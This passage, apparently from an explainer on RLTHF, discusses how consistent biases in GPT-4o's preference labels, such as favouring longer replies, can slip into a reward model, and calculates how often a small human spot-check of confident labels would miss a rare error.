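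RLTHF can also miss mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always prefers the longer reply, the reward model learns to do the same, and the wrong labels look like easy ones. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people to check a sample of the most confident labels. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 of the 161,000 pairs in HH-RLHF. This check would expose a general misunderstanding of the task, and the researchers found none. But if a mistake affected one confident label in 200, a random sample of 160 would miss it about 45% of the time.
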